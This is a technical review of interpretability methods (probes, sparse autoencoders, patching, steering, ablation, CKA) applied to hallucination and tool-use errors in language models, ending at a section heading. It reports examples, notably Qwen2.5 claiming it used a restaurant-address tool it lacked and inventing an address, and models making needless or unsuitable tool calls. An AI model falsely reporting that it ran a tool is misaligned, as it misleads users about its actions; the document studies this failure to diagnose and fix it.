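# Internal representations underlying hallucination and tool-use errors in language models

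## How a language model produces an answer or a tool call, and how each goes wrong

A large language model is a neural network that generates text one small piece at a time, predicting each piece from all the text so far. Some of its output is fluent but false, or unsupported by the information the model has, and researchers call this hallucination. Developers also connect these models to tools, which are outside programs such as search engines, calculators or payment systems. A model may then call a tool that does not exist, choose the wrong one, or call one when none is needed. Interpretability researchers look for the causes of these errors in the numbers a model computes while it runs.

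A language model can claim to have used a tool it doesn't have and make up the result. In *The Reasoning Trap*, Yin, Sha and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, to find the address of the Blue Elephant Restaurant using a tool named `get_restaurant_address`. They gave the model no tools, because the request belongs to a benchmark of tasks that no available tool can complete. The only other text in the prompt was a one-line instruction to be a helpful assistant. The model replied that it had used the tool and gave a made-up address, "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

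### From text to next-token scores

Qwen2.5, like most current language models, is a transformer, which processes text through a stack of similar layers. The model first splits the prompt into tokens, which are words or fragments of words from a fixed vocabulary. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) lists 151,669 tokens and 36 layers for Qwen3-8B, a later model in the same family. An embedding table turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers that ranges in length from hundreds in small models to tens of thousands in large ones.

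From then on the model holds one vector for each token and updates it layer by layer. The vector for one token at one layer is called a hidden state, or activation. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) calls the vector that is updated across layers the residual stream. Each layer contains an attention block followed by an MLP (multilayer perceptron) block, which is a small feed-forward network. Each block reads from the stream and adds its result back in. Qwen3-8B makes 72 of these additions for each token, so the final hidden state is the original embedding plus those 72 results.

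Attention blocks move information between tokens. Each block has several heads that work in parallel. A head computes a query vector from the current token and a key vector from that token and each earlier one, then takes the dot product of the query with every key. It converts these products into weights that add up to 1 and uses them to add a weighted mix of information from these tokens to the current token's stream. This is how the tool's name and the words "Blue Elephant" can affect what the model computes at the last token of the request. MLP blocks work on each token's vector separately. Whatever a block adds stays in the stream unless a later block removes it, so a hidden state in the late layers (roughly the last third, or layers 25 to 36 in Qwen3-8B) includes what earlier blocks added.

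After the last layer, the model converts the hidden state at the final position into a score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function turns the scores *z* into probabilities: p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ). Software picks a token, usually one with a high probability, appends it to the text, and runs the model again.

No step in this loop checks a statement against the world. The truth can affect the output only if something in the hidden states tracks it and changes the token scores. Each token also becomes part of the input for the next. Once the Blue Elephant reply contained the words for "after using the tool, I found that the address is", a street address was the most likely continuation, whether or not the model had any information about the restaurant.

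### How a model calls a tool

A tool call is also text, and the model generates it with the same loop. *Function Calling*, Qwen's developer guide for the Qwen3 models, describes a four-step protocol. An application gives the model a set of functions and instructions for using them. The model either uses one or does not. If it does, it writes out which function to run and with what inputs. The application then runs the function and returns the result so that the model can write its final answer.

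The instructions sit in the prompt, in a fixed part known as the scaffold: role instructions, a description of each tool, and a template for the format of a call. A tool's description, or schema, lists its name, its purpose, and its arguments with their types. Many models open a call with a special token reserved for that purpose, followed by the tool's name and arguments in JSON, a standard notation for structured data. Had the prompt offered the restaurant tool, a correct call might have looked like this:

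`{"name": "get_restaurant_address", "arguments": {"restaurant": "Blue Elephant"}}`

Gong, Han and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* that when Qwen3 runs without written reasoning, it calls a tool if the special token that opens a tool call gets the highest score at the first generated position, and otherwise answers directly. This gives researchers a convenient place to study the choice.

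*Tool use*, a guide from Hugging Face, whose library for running models is widely used, stresses that a model cannot run a tool itself. In its example, a user asks for the current temperature in Paris. The model writes a call to `get_current_temperature` with the location "Paris, France" and the unit "celsius", the application appends the result, 22, to the conversation, and the model turns that into a sentence. The user had mentioned neither France nor Celsius. The model was right to fill in both here, but filling in details in the same way also produced Foodville.

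In the Blue Elephant case, the model had no tool list or call format, and it described a call in ordinary prose. The application had nothing to run, so no result came back to contradict the reply.

### The kinds of error, and which ones a format check catches

A format check is a program that compares a call with the tool descriptions. It tests whether the JSON parses, whether the named tool is on the list, whether the required arguments are there, and whether each has the right type. The table shows the results of such a check on variations of the restaurant request. The last row is the reply that Yin and colleagues recorded, and the other rows are illustrations.

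| Error | Example | Does a format check catch it? |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | The user asks where the restaurant is, without mentioning a tool, and the model writes a made-up street. | No, there is no call to check |
| Invented tool | The tool list contains only a calculator, and the model calls `get_restaurant_address`. | Yes |
| Unsuitable tool | The tool list contains only a calculator, and the model calls the calculator. | No, if the call is well formed |
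| Wrong argument value | The user wants the London branch, and the call has "Paris" as the city. | No |
| Missing argument | The tool requires a city, and the call leaves it out. | Yes |
| Needless call | The user pastes in the address and asks for it in capital letters, and the model calls the address tool. | No |
| Answering as if a tool had run | The model reports that it used the tool and gives an invented address. | No, there is no call to check |

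Researchers have recorded most of these errors in practice. When a user asked for a vehicle to take a different highway and the only available tool was `update_calibration`, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct called it, with the explanation that the sensors had to be up to date first. *Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* (2025) describes a milder error, in which a model selects `send_sms` for a request to send an email. The same paper attributes many invented tool names to patterns learned in training, which lead the model to write the name such a tool would usually have instead of the one in the prompt.

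Papers define tool hallucination differently, which makes their hallucination rates hard to compare. Yin and colleagues count inventing a tool, using an available one that is irrelevant to the request, and inventing tool output. Qi, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Mitigating Hallucination Escape in Tool-Using LLM Agents*, also include invalid arguments. Healy, Srinivasan and colleagues (2026), in *Internal Representations as Indicators of Hallucinations in Agent Tool Selection*, add "tool bypass", where the model produces an output itself instead of using a tool it has. *ToolHACE* (2026), a dataset of answers written after a tool call, has a separate label for answers that offer an action no available tool can perform, such as making a booking. The usual term for a needless call is "over-calling", which covers any call made when the model should have answered directly, asked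 a question or declined.

Besides checking a tool call afterwards, developers can prevent badly formed ones with constrained decoding, which OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) explains. After each token, the software works out which tokens the schema would allow next and sets the probability of all the others to zero. On OpenAI's own test of complicated schemas, a GPT-4o model scored 93% with training alone and 100% with the constraint added. OpenAI warned that the values inside a valid JSON object could still be wrong. Similarly, according to *Tool Calling*, part of the documentation for the open-source model-serving program vLLM, a developer who forces a particular function gets "a validly-parsable function call - not a high-quality one".

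Forcing the format can turn an error that a check would catch into one that it would miss. If the schema requires a city and the user has not named one, a constrained model must put something in the field rather than omit it. Models tend to fill in missing values even without this constraint. *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), a synthesis of research on agent failures, cites a study in which models with too little information made up plausible values when they should have asked the user. vLLM also has a setting that guarantees at least one call to a tool on the supplied list. If the list contained only a calculator, that setting would prevent a call to the non-existent restaurant tool but produce a useless call to the calculator.

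Errors that software checks miss are common. Yeats, Kennedy and colleagues (2026), in *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model*, sorted the responses of 18 models to 750 requests each from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, a standard test of tool use. Qwen3-8B got 88.8% right. Wrong values made up 5.5% of its responses and unnecessary calls 0.9%, together more than half of its errors. Most of the rest were arguments of the wrong type, which software can catch. Invented tool or argument names made up only 0.4% of responses, but these requests come with a usable tool, so they rarely lead to the Blue Elephant error. Yeats and colleagues could count the wrong values because the benchmark supplies correct answers. An application in use has no correct answers to check against, which is one reason to ask whether the model's hidden states indicate when a call is wrong.

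### Three levels of explanation

Three things could explain why the model invented an address. The first is its internal state. The hidden states at the end of the prompt led to high scores for the opening words of a compliant reply, and those a few dozen tokens later led to high scores for a made-up street. The second is training. Developers set the model's weights, the fixed numbers that determine what each block computes, by adjusting them over a great deal of text and then over examples of good answers. This may have favoured a complete, helpful-looking reply over an admission that the tool was missing. The third is the prompt, which named a tool as though it existed, contained an instruction to use it, and included no list of available tools that would have shown otherwise.

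All three can be true at once because they describe different points in one computation. Training determines the weights, the weights and the text so far determine the hidden states, and the hidden states determine the scores. Training and the prompt therefore both affect the output through the hidden states, and chance enters only when the software picks a token.

Yin and colleagues recorded two other replies that show why an explanation at a single level can be incomplete. They asked the same model, in much the same words, to check reviews of a restaurant named Mama's Kitchen with another tool it did not have. This time it replied that it had no access to such a tool and suggested Google Reviews and Yelp. The weights were identical, so a general remark about training cannot explain why only one request failed. They also gave the Blue Elephant request to a copy of the model that they had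 trained further on mathematics problems. Its weights were different, but it also invented an address, "123 S Street, Anytown". Single replies like these may partly reflect chance, and they cannot show which level matters most.

Qi and colleagues studied one failure at all three levels. They removed the tool list from the prompt and had six models write ten calls for each request. The most common tool name for a request accounted for an average of 61% to 78% of the calls, depending on the model, which suggests habits from training. They then restored the list but replaced the correct tool with an equivalent one under another name. The share of requests for which Llama-3.1-8B chose a wrong or unavailable tool rose from 22.7% to 50.4%. Four recent, stronger models started at 3.9% to 8.6% and rose to between 19.6% and 31.4%. A simple classifier applied to the hidden states at layer 19 of 32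 in Qwen-3.5-9B predicted with 86% accuracy whether the listed tool conflicted with the model's habit.

Explanations at all three levels can be true, but the best one should predict failures that nobody has yet observed and point to a remedy that works. An internal explanation of the Blue Elephant error should identify a state that appears before other invented calls, and changing that state should stop the inventions without affecting legitimate calls. If training is the better explanation, models trained in a certain way should fail more often across many prompts, and different training should reduce the failures. An explanation based on the prompt should identify which wordings or tool lists cause failures, and rewriting them should help across different models.

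A remedy also has to work outside the conditions it was developed in. Qi and colleagues tested five published methods, three that retrain the model and two that alter its hidden states. In the tool set-up used for tuning, the methods lowered the error rate by 8.0 percentage points on average. Five variants of that set-up changed names, descriptions or arguments, or added lookalike tools. Across these variants, the methods raised the error rate by a combined 13.5 points. None of the five methods had a lower average error rate across all six set-ups than the unmodified model.

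## Methods for locating an internal cause: probes, sparse features, patching and steering

To look for an internal cause of errors like the Blue Elephant reply, researchers use probes and sparse autoencoders to read hidden states while the model runs as usual. They also use patching, steering and ablation to change a hidden state and then let the model continue from there. In *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) argue that reading a state can show only that it occurs together with a behaviour, and that researchers have to change the state to show that it affects the behaviour. They add that many interpretability papers describe evidence of association in causal terms.

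### A toy model with two numbers per state

Hidden states of two numbers are enough to show how the methods differ, though real ones are much longer. Suppose a model is asked to use a tool it does not have. In two runs it correctly replies that the tool is missing, and in two it hallucinates an address. Its hidden states at one layer and one token are as follows.

| Run | Reply | Hidden state |
|---|---|---|
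| C1 | Says the tool is missing | (3, 2) |
| C2 | Says the tool is missing | (5, 4) |
| H1 | Invents an address | (1, 1) |
| H2 | Invents an address | (1, −1) |

Suppose also that the later layers use only the second number. If it is above 1.5, the model writes that the tool is missing. Otherwise, it invents an address. A researcher studying a real model would be trying to find this rule.

The mean of the correct states is (4, 3) and the mean of the hallucinated states is (1, 0), so the mean difference is (3, 3). A new run, N, has the state (2, 1). It lies 1.4 units from the hallucinated mean and 2.8 from the correct mean, so a classifier that picks the nearer mean predicts a hallucination. The prediction is right, because N's second number is only 1.

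### Linear probes

A probe is a small classifier trained on hidden states to predict a property, such as whether a call is wrong. To build one, researchers record the hidden state at a chosen layer and token in many runs, label each run as correct or hallucinated, and fit a logistic regression:

p = σ(w·h + b)

Here h is the hidden state, w is a list of weights of the same length, b is a constant, and σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ˣ) turns any number into a probability. Fitting adjusts w and b so that p is high for hallucinated runs and low for correct ones. In the toy model, w = (−1, −1) and b = 4 give the same boundary as the nearer-mean rule. N's probability of hallucination is σ(−2 − 1 + 4) = σ(1), or 73%, compared with 27% for C1 and 88% for H1.

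An accurate probe shows that the hidden state contains information about the error in a form that a weighted sum can pick out, but not that the model uses this information. A probe that used only the first number would also sort the four runs perfectly, since that number is 3 or 5 in the correct runs and 1 in the others. Yet the later layers do not use that number. In a real model, the unused number might reflect the topic of the request or be left over from an earlier step.

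A failed probe is also weak evidence, because the information may be present in a form that a weighted sum cannot extract. A more flexible probe, such as a small neural network, may extract it, but it may instead compute the answer from other information in the state. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, therefore recommend simple probes and treat them mainly as a source of hypotheses for causal tests. They also accept probes as detectors, because a detector can be useful even if it relies on information that the model does not use.

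### Sparse autoencoders, transcoders and attribution graphs

A probe finds only what its labels describe. A sparse autoencoder needs no labels. It is a small network that rewrites a hidden state as a sum of a few features, each of which is a fixed direction with a strength:

z = ReLU(W_in h + b_in),  ĥ = W_out z

The ReLU function sets negative values to zero, so z lists the strength of each active feature. The columns of W_out hold the directions, and ĥ is the reconstructed state. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖z‖₁, which is the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the total strength of the features. The dictionary has more features than the hidden state has numbers, typically 4 to 8 times as many in the middle layers and 8 to 16 times as many in the late layers, according to Barez and colleagues. To label a feature, researchers or another language model look at the texts that activate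 it most and describe what those texts have in common.

The result may be only one of several possible descriptions of the state. A dictionary with the directions (1, 0) and (0, 1) rewrites C1 as 3 units of one plus 2 units of the other, which separates the number that matters from the one that does not. A dictionary with a single feature pointing towards (3, 2) reconstructs C1 equally well but mixes the two numbers together. The penalty for this run is lower with the mixed feature, because the total strength is about 3.6 instead of 5.

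Real dictionaries have similar problems. When researchers retrain a sparse autoencoder from a different random start, often fewer than half of its features stay the same, according to Barez and colleagues. In a badly tuned one, 10% to 50% of the features may almost never activate. A feature can also miss cases that fit its label. For example, a feature for words starting with S may not activate on "short" because a narrower feature for that word activates instead. A sensible label is also weak evidence. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) cites evidence that sparse autoencoders can get similar interpretability scores on a trained transformer and on one with random weights.

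A sparse autoencoder describes a state but not the computation that produced it. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024) explored transcoders to capture that computation. A transcoder takes the input of an MLP block and predicts the block's output through a wide layer of sparse features, so it can replace the block. *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025) used a cross-layer version, whose features read the residual stream at one layer and contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones.

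From these features they build an attribution graph, a map of the steps that led to one token on one prompt. They replace the MLP blocks with transcoder features, keep the attention patterns from the original run, and add a correction wherever the features fail to reproduce the original output. The nodes of the graph are active features, prompt tokens, corrections and possible output tokens. The edge from a source s to a target t has the weight

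A(s→t) = a(s) × w(s→t)

where a(s) is the activation of the source and w(s→t) is the direct linear effect of one unit of it on the target. The edges entering a feature add up to its input. Finally, the researchers prune the graph, which typically removes about nine-tenths of the nodes at a cost of 20% of the behaviour explained.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) applied the method to Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*. The model completed "the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and the graph showed a path from Dallas through features for Texas. Such a graph is a hypothesis about the real model, so they tested it on that model by suppressing the Texas features and activating features for California. The model then output "Sacramento".

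Attribution graphs leave a good deal unexplained. Lindsey and colleagues got satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. The corrections that make the replacement model match the original have no interpretation, and they can be large. Ameisen and colleagues tested replacement models without these corrections on a set of prompts that excluded the easiest ones. The best replacement for an 18-layer model predicted the same next token as the original on 50% of them. The graph also takes the attention patterns as given, so it shows what information moved between tokens but not why. This is a serious gap for tool-use errors, where the question may be why the model attended to a tool's name in the request and not to the tool list.

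The graph can also misrepresent the steps in the model's computation. In a small logical model whose true computation was known, *Cross-Layer Transcoders are incentivized to learn Unfaithful Circuits* found that the features could replace a chain of several steps with a sum of one-step shortcuts and still produce the right output. Common sparsity penalties encouraged this substitution.

### Activation patching

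Activation patching copies a hidden state from one run into another to see whether the behaviour follows. Researchers start with a pair of prompts that differ as little as possible, one leading to the good behaviour and one to the failure. They save the hidden states of the good run. Then they run the failing prompt, and at layer l and token q they replace its hidden state with the saved one:

h(l, q) in the failing run ← h(l, q) from the good run

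The later layers continue from the altered state. Repeating this over many pairs gives a recovery rate, the share of failing runs that now show the good behaviour. Varying the layer and token shows where the difference between the runs matters. Tool-use prompts have so many parts that it is hard to tell which one affects the decision, so Gong and colleagues used pairs that differ only in the verb of the request.

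In the toy model, patching C1's state into run N changes (2, 1) to (3, 2), and the model outputs a message that the tool is missing. Patching C1 into H1 and C2 into H2 also removes the error, so the recovery rate for those two runs is 100%. This shows that something in the state determines the reply. Patching one number at a time shows that it is the second number, which a probe could not have separated from the first. Copying only the first number gives (3, 1), and N's output still contains an invented address. Copying only the second gives (2, 2), and the error disappears.

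A recovery rate counts only complete changes of behaviour. A graded measure uses a score M, such as the logit of the token that opens a tool call:

recovery = (M patched − M failing) / (M good − M failing)

A value of 0 means that patching did not change the score, and 1 means that it closed the whole gap. The value can also fall below 0 or rise above 1, and it becomes unstable when the two runs have nearly equal scores.

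High recovery from patching late layers is little evidence about the cause. The next token's logits depend only on the final hidden state at the last position, so patching that state must reproduce the good run's scores, and patching just before it is nearly guaranteed to do the same. The earliest layer and the token at which patching works are more informative, but they only show a place that the deciding information passes through, and other layers may have computed it.

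*Mechanistic Interpretability for Large Language Model Alignment* (Naseem, 2026) calls activation patching the "gold standard for causal attribution", but notes that it takes a lot of computation. Joshi and colleagues more cautiously argue that a successful patch shows that changing the patched state changes the behaviour on the prompts tested, but not that the state is the only mechanism or that the effect will carry over to new kinds of prompt.

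### Mean-difference steering

Patching needs a matching good run for every failure. Steering uses one vector for all of them. Researchers collect hidden states at the same layer and token from runs with the unwanted behaviour (group A) and runs with the wanted behaviour (group B), take the mean of each group, and add the difference while the model runs:

h ← h + α (mean of B − mean of A)

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes towards the unwanted behaviour. With α = 1, the toy vector (3, 3) moves N to (5, 4) and H2 to (4, 2), and the output of both runs now states that the tool is missing. With α = 0.5, N moves to (3.5, 2.5), which corrects its output, but H2 reaches only (2.5, 0.5) and its output still contains an invented address. A study that reports only one strength can therefore make the same vector look reliable or useless, depending on the strength chosen.

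If steering works, moving the state in that direction affects the behaviour under the conditions tested. The direction may still contain much that is irrelevant, because a mean difference includes everything that differs between the groups. For example, half of the toy vector acts on a number that the later layers never use. If the failing prompts in a real study were also longer or on other topics, the vector would include those differences too. Barez and colleagues add that steering vectors can be unreliable on new tasks and can produce the wanted behaviour through a mechanism the model does not normally use.

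One reason is that an intervention can create states that the model never produces by itself. Steering C2 with α = 1 gives (8, 7), far from all the recorded states. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) showed that common interventions often have this effect. Researchers can check for it by comparing the length and direction of altered states with those of natural ones. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) made this check and also compared patches at two positions. Patching one token position in Gemma 3, a Google model, recovered 24.3% of the confidence the model expressed in words, while patching the next position recovered none. The disturbance was about the same size at both positions, so disturbance alone could not explain the result.

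### Ablation

Ablation removes something and measures what the model can no longer do. The target may be a single neuron (one unit inside an MLP block), an attention head, a whole block or a direction in the residual stream. For neurons, *FearCaut-Qwen* (2026), a study of how a vision-language model judges hazards, multiplied the chosen activations by a number s. Setting s = 0 switches the neurons off, a value between 0 and 1 weakens them, and a value above 1 amplifies them. Some researchers substitute the neuron's average activation for zero, since zero may itself be an unusual value. To remove a direction w from a hidden state, they subtract the part of the state that lies along it:

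h ← h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

In C1, setting the second number to zero gives (3, 0), and the model invents an address. Setting the first to zero gives (0, 2), and the reply stays correct. Ablation therefore identifies the second number as the one that supports the right answer. It cannot repair H1, because setting the second number to zero there gives (1, 0), and the model still hallucinates. Ablation repairs an error only if an active component produces it, but the toy model invents an address because a signal is too weak, so there is no faulty component to remove.

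### Necessity and sufficiency

A component is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour, and sufficient if it can produce the behaviour without help from the other components. Barez and colleagues turn both into scores. Let M be a measure of the behaviour, such as the share of runs in which the model admits that the tool is missing:

necessity = 1 − (M with the component ablated / M in the normal run)

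sufficiency = M with everything else replaced / M in the normal run

The replacement values come from a reference, such as the failing runs. For the second toy number, necessity over the two correct runs is 1 − 0/2 = 1. Keeping the second number and taking the first from H1 and H2 gives (1, 2) and (1, 4), which both produce the correct reply, so the second number's sufficiency is also 1. The first number's necessity and sufficiency are both 0.

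Models often have several routes to the same output, so a component can have a low necessity score even when the model uses it, because ablating it may change nothing. According to Barez and colleagues, a circuit (a set of connected components) typically explains 60% to 80% of the variance in a behaviour and is rarely small, necessary and sufficient at once.

Studies of tool use often apply a looser test of sufficiency. Gong and colleagues add a vector to prompts that normally get a text answer, then divide the rise in the tool-call logit by the normal gap between these prompts and those that normally lead to a call. For their necessity score, they subtract the vector from prompts that normally lead to a call and divide the fall in the logit by the same gap. The sufficiency test leaves everything else in the model in place, including any contribution from the tool descriptions and format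 template. A high sufficiency score therefore means that the vector is sufficient in a prompt already set up for tool calls, but it may not be sufficient elsewhere.

Showing that a suspected internal state causes an error requires two tests. Removing the state from failing runs should stop the error, and adding it to successful runs should cause the error.

### Controls

Each of these methods can give an impressive result for an uninteresting reason. A sound study needs at least five controls.

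| Control | Procedure | What it can expose |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out data | Choose the probe, vector, layer and strength on some requests, and report results on others | A result that holds only for the requests used to find it |
| Random vectors of equal length | Add many random vectors at the same layer and token | An effect that any disturbance of that size would have |
| Shuffled labels | Assign the labels at random and train the probe again | A probe that can fit anything, or overlap between training and test requests |
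| Text-only baseline | Train a classifier that sees the request but no hidden states | A probe that recognises a type of request and not the error |
| Decisions already correct | Apply the intervention to runs that needed no change | A remedy that breaks good decisions |

The toy example fails the control for shuffled labels. There are 16 ways to label four points as correct or hallucinated, and a straight line can reproduce 14 of them, so the perfect separation of the four runs means almost nothing. Larger states make this worse, because a linear probe on states of 4,096 numbers can reproduce practically any labelling of up to 4,097 runs. Only accuracy on new runs counts. Barez and colleagues recommend subtracting the probe's accuracy on random labels from it.

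The toy steering vector also compares poorly with random vectors. It is 4.2 units long, and 46% of all two-number vectors of that length would also correct run N. In a state with 4,096 numbers, however, a random vector of that length would usually change any single number by less than 0.1. A steering vector can therefore outperform random vectors much more easily in a real model, and doing so rules out little more than the possibility that any disturbance of that size would have the same effect.

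Li and Li (2026), in *When Does Correction Become Repair?*, therefore added harder comparisons where their design allowed: the same vector with its sign reversed, the same vector at the wrong layer, and a vector made for a different error. In their main tests, they also used 59 random vectors and calculated p = (1 + k) / 60, where k is the number of random vectors that did at least as well as the real one. However strong the real effect, p cannot fall below 1/60, or about 0.017. With only a handful of random vectors, this minimum is above the usual 0.05 threshold. For ablation, *FearCaut-Qwen* used as many random neurons as chosen ones, with the same distribution across layers.

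A text-only baseline matters because tool-use errors often follow from obvious features of the request. If every failing prompt lacks a tool list and every successful prompt has one, a probe can score perfectly by detecting the list, but a classifier that sees only the text would do as well. Barez and colleagues cite a 2026 study in which AI agents had to predict how a model would behave under changed conditions. Tools for reading activations gave the agents no advantage over the transcript alone.

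An intervention can improve results overall while breaking decisions that were already correct, so those decisions need a separate check. Li and Li study models that can call a tool, ask for clarification, answer directly or decline. Steering a model away from a needless call may lead it to ask a pointless question instead, so they count how many changed decisions end at the right action. They also measure the harm to correct decisions, both as a share of all correct decisions and as a share of those the intervention touched. If an intervention touches 100 of 1,000 correct decisions and breaks 50, the harm is 5% by the first measure and 50% by the second.

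## Measuring how activations diverge across layers

Researchers use "divergence" to describe differences in activations between a model before and after training, between correct and hallucinated runs of one model, or between an earlier and a later layer within one run. Each comparison has its own measure, and a large divergence means something different in each.

| Comparison | Measure | Value when nothing differs |
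|---|---|---|
| One model before and after training, on the same inputs | Centered kernel alignment (CKA) | 1 |
| Correct and hallucinated runs of one model | Discrimination score | 0 |
| An earlier layer and the last layer, at one token of one run | Jensen–Shannon divergence | 0 |

Yin and colleagues used CKA and the discrimination score to study why Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the model in the Blue Elephant example, hallucinates more tools after reinforcement learning. Their results are the best-known evidence that late layers matter for tool hallucination, but they conclude more than the two measures support.

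### Before and after training: centered kernel alignment

CKA is a score from 0 to 1 for how similarly two models, or two layers, arrange the same set of inputs. Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, introduced it as a way to compare neural networks. Researchers run n inputs through both models and record one hidden state per input at a chosen layer. The states from one model form the rows of a matrix X, and those from the other form the rows of Y. Each matrix then gives a Gram matrix:

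K = XXᵀ,  L = YYᵀ

The entry of K in row i and column j is the dot product of the states for inputs i and j. K is therefore a table of how similar the model's states are for every pair of inputs. The Hilbert–Schmidt independence criterion (HSIC) measures how well the two tables agree:

HSIC(K, L) = tr(KHLH) / (n − 1)²

Here tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, and H = I − 11ᵀ/n is the centering matrix, which subtracts the average state. Because of H, moving every state by the same amount has no effect. CKA then divides by the size of each table:

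CKA = HSIC(K, L) / √(HSIC(K, K) × HSIC(L, L))

The survey *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the result as the cosine of the angle between the two centered Gram matrices. The division also means that doubling all of a model's activations leaves the score unchanged.

Rotating all activations also leaves CKA unchanged. A rotation multiplies X by a matrix Q for which QQᵀ = I, so the new Gram matrix is XQQᵀXᵀ = XXᵀ. If a model's states after training were a rotated copy of its states before training, CKA would be exactly 1. The same algebra covers reordering the neurons. Kornblith and colleagues wanted this property because two networks can hold the same information in different neurons. They still wanted the score to change when activations are stretched more in some directions than in others. They proved that a measure unaffected by any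 invertible linear change cannot distinguish representations once each state has at least as many numbers as there are inputs, a common situation with language models.

The toy model from the previous section shows that CKA reveals little about behaviour. Its four states were (3, 2), (5, 4), (1, 1) and (1, −1), and the model reported a missing tool only if the second number was above 1.5. Suppose training changes all four states in one of the following ways and leaves the later layers unchanged.

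| Change to the states | CKA with the original states | Runs that invent an address |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 2 of 4 |
| First number becomes zero | 0.97 | 2 of 4 |
| Second number becomes zero | 0.95 | 4 of 4 |
| Clockwise rotation by 90 degrees | 1 | 4 of 4 |

Erasing the number that the model ignores gives almost the same CKA score as erasing the number it depends on. The rotation ruins every reply without lowering CKA at all. In a real model, the later layers also change during training and may compensate, which is another reason the score alone cannot show harm.

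### What mathematics training did to tool inputs

Yin and colleagues used group relative policy optimization (GRPO) to train Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that involve no tools. GRPO is a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to each problem and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The trained model hallucinated more tools than the original. The researchers then compared the two models' residual streams after each of the 28 layers, both on mathematics problems and on requests from SimpleToolHalluBench, the benchmark that contains the Blue Elephant request.

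CKA stayed above 0.9 at every layer on mathematics problems but fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers on tool requests. Yin and colleagues concluded that the training had preserved the model's processing of mathematics but caused a "collapse" in its representations of tool requests.

A score of 0.75 is low for two versions of one model, though a lower one has been reported. Tang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *From Representations to Computational Trajectories*, compared seven open models with no common origin, using 200 questions from a truthfulness test. CKA for the pairs ranged from 0.61 to 0.80, averaging 0.69. The same models with random weights averaged 0.46, so training on similar text seems to make unrelated models more alike. They also compared base models with versions trained further to follow instructions. These pairs averaged 0.80 at layer 18, but Qwen3-1.7B scored only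 0.67 against its instruction-following version. Ordinary further training can therefore lower CKA about as much as the mathematics training did. The comparison is rough because the score also depends on which inputs researchers choose.

Sample size also affects CKA. Tang and colleagues generated two unrelated sets of random vectors, each with 200 vectors of 8,192 numbers, and got a CKA of 0.976. Because the vectors had far more dimensions than there were inputs, they were nearly at right angles to one another. The largest entries in both Gram matrices were therefore on the diagonal, which compares each vector with itself, so the two matrices looked alike. After a correction, the score fell to 0.001. When they compared unrelated models at layer 18, the correction lowered the average only from 0.72 to 0.65. According to *Centered Kernel Distance* (2026), no estimator of CKA can be unbiased,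 and measures that divide by scale need more samples because researchers must also estimate the denominator accurately.

Yin and colleagues do not mention correcting for this bias. It pushes scores up, so it cannot explain the low score on tool requests, but it may have raised the score on mathematics problems.

The gap between the two kinds of input could also arise because one set is more varied than the other. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) derives a formula showing that irrelevant noise can lower CKA between otherwise identical representations. The noise lowers CKA more when the states vary less from input to input. If each state is a single number, CKA is the squared correlation between the values before and after training. Suppose training adds unrelated noise with a variance of 1 to every state. If the original values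 have a variance of 9 across the mathematics problems, CKA is 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90. If they have a variance of only 3 across the tool requests, it is 3/(3 + 1) = 0.75. The same noise would therefore produce scores that match the two thresholds in the paper. Tool requests may well be less varied, since many begin with an instruction to use a named tool. Measuring the spread of each set would show whether they are.

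The experiment also lacks a third kind of input, such as history questions, that involves neither mathematics nor tools. If CKA fell below 0.75 on those too, the training would have changed how the model processes everything except mathematics, and the drop would not explain why tool use in particular gets worse.

### The reverse experiment in Appendix E

An appendix to the same paper comes close to testing the idea that reinforcement learning preserves whatever it trains on. Yin and colleagues trained another copy of the model with ReCall, which uses reinforcement learning to teach a model to reason and call tools, on SynTool, a set of synthetic problems that require several tools. If the idea is correct, CKA should have stayed high on tool inputs and dropped on mathematics.

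In the first few layers, CKA fell to about 0.86 to 0.88 for both tool inputs and mathematics problems, and the two curves stayed close together through the rest of the model. The text describes the tool inputs as SynTool problems, but the graph's legend says SimpleToolHalluBench. The asymmetry in the main experiment did not reappear in reverse, as Yin and colleagues acknowledge. The main result may therefore be specific to training on GSM8K or to the inputs they compared, and cannot count as a general effect of reasoning RL.

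The appendix also weakens the link between drift and hallucination. On tool inputs, the tool-trained model's representations changed less than the mathematics-trained model's, with a CKA of at least 0.86 against less than 0.75. Yet the tool-trained model hallucinated on 90% of requests that came without tools, up from 35% before training. A fairly small change as measured by CKA can accompany a very large change in behaviour. Yin and colleagues suggest that tool training moves the representations specifically along the dimensions in which requests with missing tools become fragile. CKA cannot support this, because it reduces the change to one number that contains no information about direction.

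They also computed CKA separately for the outputs of the attention and MLP blocks in the tool-trained model. Both curves fell smoothly, with no single layer or block standing out, and resembled the curve for the residual stream. MLP outputs changed slightly more than attention outputs. A change in an early layer affects every later block, so this measurement does not show where the change began.

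### Correct and hallucinated runs: the discrimination score

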